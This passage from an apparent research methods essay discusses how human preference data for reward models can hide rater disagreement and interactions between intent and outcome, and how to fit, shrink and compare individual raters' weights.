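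Changing the mix of raters changes the weights on intent and outcome, but the scores remain additive. If 80% of raters consider only intent, the scores become about 0 when both are bad, 0.6 when only the outcome is good, 2.1 when only the intent is good, and 2.7 when both are good.

A very different population could produce the same data. Suppose half of the raters approve of a case only if both features are good, and the other half approve if either one is. Each rater again picks an approved case over one they disapprove of 98% of the time and guesses otherwise. Their pooled percentages match those in the table, so the fitted scores are also the same. But every rater uses a strong interaction, with a contrast of 4 for those who require both features and −4 for those who accept either.

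Asking each person to compare the same pair twice would distinguish these populations. A rater who considers only intent would give matching answers about 96% of the time when comparing "good intent only" with "good outcome only". In the second population, everyone is guessing on that pair, so each person's two answers would match only half the time. Halpern and colleagues describe this problem more generally, noting that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly split one, but two comparisons can under fairly mild conditions.

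The additive result also depends on which pairs the labelers saw. If every comparison included the case with both features bad, the best-fitting scores would be 0, 1.05, 1.05 and 4, with an interaction contrast of 1.9. If every comparison included the case with both features good, the contrast would be −1.9. The same raters could produce a reward model that appears to give high scores only when both features are good, or one that appears to give them when either is good. The problem is detectable from the pooled percentages, because one good feature is worth 1.05 in log-odds while two are worth 4 instead of 2.1, but it isn't detectable from the finished scores alone.

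Some developers train on the majority's verdict instead of the labelers' individual choices. Here that would erase the difference between the 74% and 98% majorities, because both would count as 100%.

### Fitting each person separately

Individual differences can be large. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked language models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. The rankings fitted with the Bradley-Terry model had an average correlation of only 0.043 with the overall ranking. Noise must explain part of this low correlation, since a ranking based on one person's choices is much less certain than one based on everybody's. The repeated judgments in the protocol would help separate real disagreement from inconsistency.

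Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, shows how to use small amounts of data per person. Raj predicted how 1,394 people would rate AI responses on a 100-point scale by adjusting a shared reward model's scores. With one adjustment for everyone, the typical error was 25.5 points. Fitting each person separately reduced it to 23.7, and moving each person's fit part of the way toward the group average reduced it to 23.3. The estimate for each person is

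estimate = ω × own fit + (1 − ω) × group average
ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance between people and V is the uncertainty, also as a variance, of that person's own fit. If a rater's interaction contrast is 3 with a V of 3, the group average is 1 and τ² is 1, then ω is 0.25 and the estimate is 1.5.

This shrinkage works well when people vary around a common value, but it could mislead in the pooling example. The intent raters give intent a weight of 4 and the outcome raters give it 0, so shrinkage would pull everyone toward 2, a weight that nobody has. Researchers should look for separate groups first, then shrink each person's estimate toward that person's group. Demographics probably won't identify these groups. Raj tested six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, and only gender had a reliable effect, which explained less than 2% of the variation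 in how high people's ratings were.

Chen and colleagues found that people differed in stable ways in the weight they gave to features such as length, but that the typical history of six conversations was too short for estimating those weights well. Personal information improved the prediction of choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a better pooled model. The protocol collects 124 judgments per person, which should make individual weights easier to estimate. Before recruiting anyone, researchers should simulate raters who follow known rules and check that the analysis recovers those rules.

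*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) reports two studies that built individual reward models for 30 people, nine of whom judged dilemmas involving a self-driving car. Within each study, everyone labeled the same 50 scenarios, so the researchers could measure how much people agreed. The system first talked with each person about their reasons, on the theory that people work out their preferences as they reflect. If that is right, asking raters to explain their judgments could change the rule they use, so any interviews should come after the ratings.

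### What would count as agreement?

A reward model and a group of people can agree on their weights (how much each feature matters on average), their rule for combining the features, or their ranking of the cases. Agreement on one doesn't guarantee agreement on the others.

| | Means harm, injured | Means harm, recovers | Means to help, injured | Means to help, recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
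| Group A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Group B | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Group C | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Group A ranks the cases as the reward model does and has the same average effects, 4 points for intent and 2 for outcome. But it follows a different rule, in which a good outcome is worth three points when the nurse means to help and only one when the nurse means harm. Group B adds intent and outcome, as the reward model does, and ranks the cases the same way, but it gives intent five times the weight of outcome instead of twice. Group C also adds them but gives outcome more weight than intent, which reverses the order of the two middle cases.

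If a reward model ranks responses as human raters do, best-of-N sampling would pick the responses people would pick, at least among the tested cases. If its weights match theirs, training would favor good intent relative to good outcome about as strongly as people's choices warrant. If the rule matches too, researchers have better grounds for predicting the scores of untested combinations.

Researchers need to adjust the ratings before comparing weights, because some people use only the middle of the scale and others use all of it. Giving each person their own slope and offset, as Raj did, corrects for this. As long as the slope is positive, the adjustment preserves the person's ranking of the cases and keeps parallel lines parallel. Any remaining disagreement about ranking or additivity is therefore not due to a person's general habit of giving high, low or cautious ratings.

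The test should compare each reward model with individual raters as well as with the pool. A useful yardstick is how well one person's judgments predict another's. If a reward model predicts a typical person's judgments as well as another person's do, it would be unreasonable to expect much more from a single score.

Researchers should also report agreement separately for cases that divide people. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 people's judgments of each item, as both ratings and pairwise choices. Reward models' scores matched human ratings less well where people's preferences diverged, even when the responses were of similar overall quality. In the nurse example, the divisive cases will probably be those that pair a good intent with a bad outcome or the reverse.

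A mismatch would be most striking where people are unanimous, but even that would not prove that the labels were bad. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model limited to scoring responses by a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response below another that every labeler considered worse, because the weights that best fit the other comparisons may put that pair in the wrong order. If a reward model scored the malicious nurse above the kind one with everything else equal, researchers would need to check the training comparisons before blaming the labelers.
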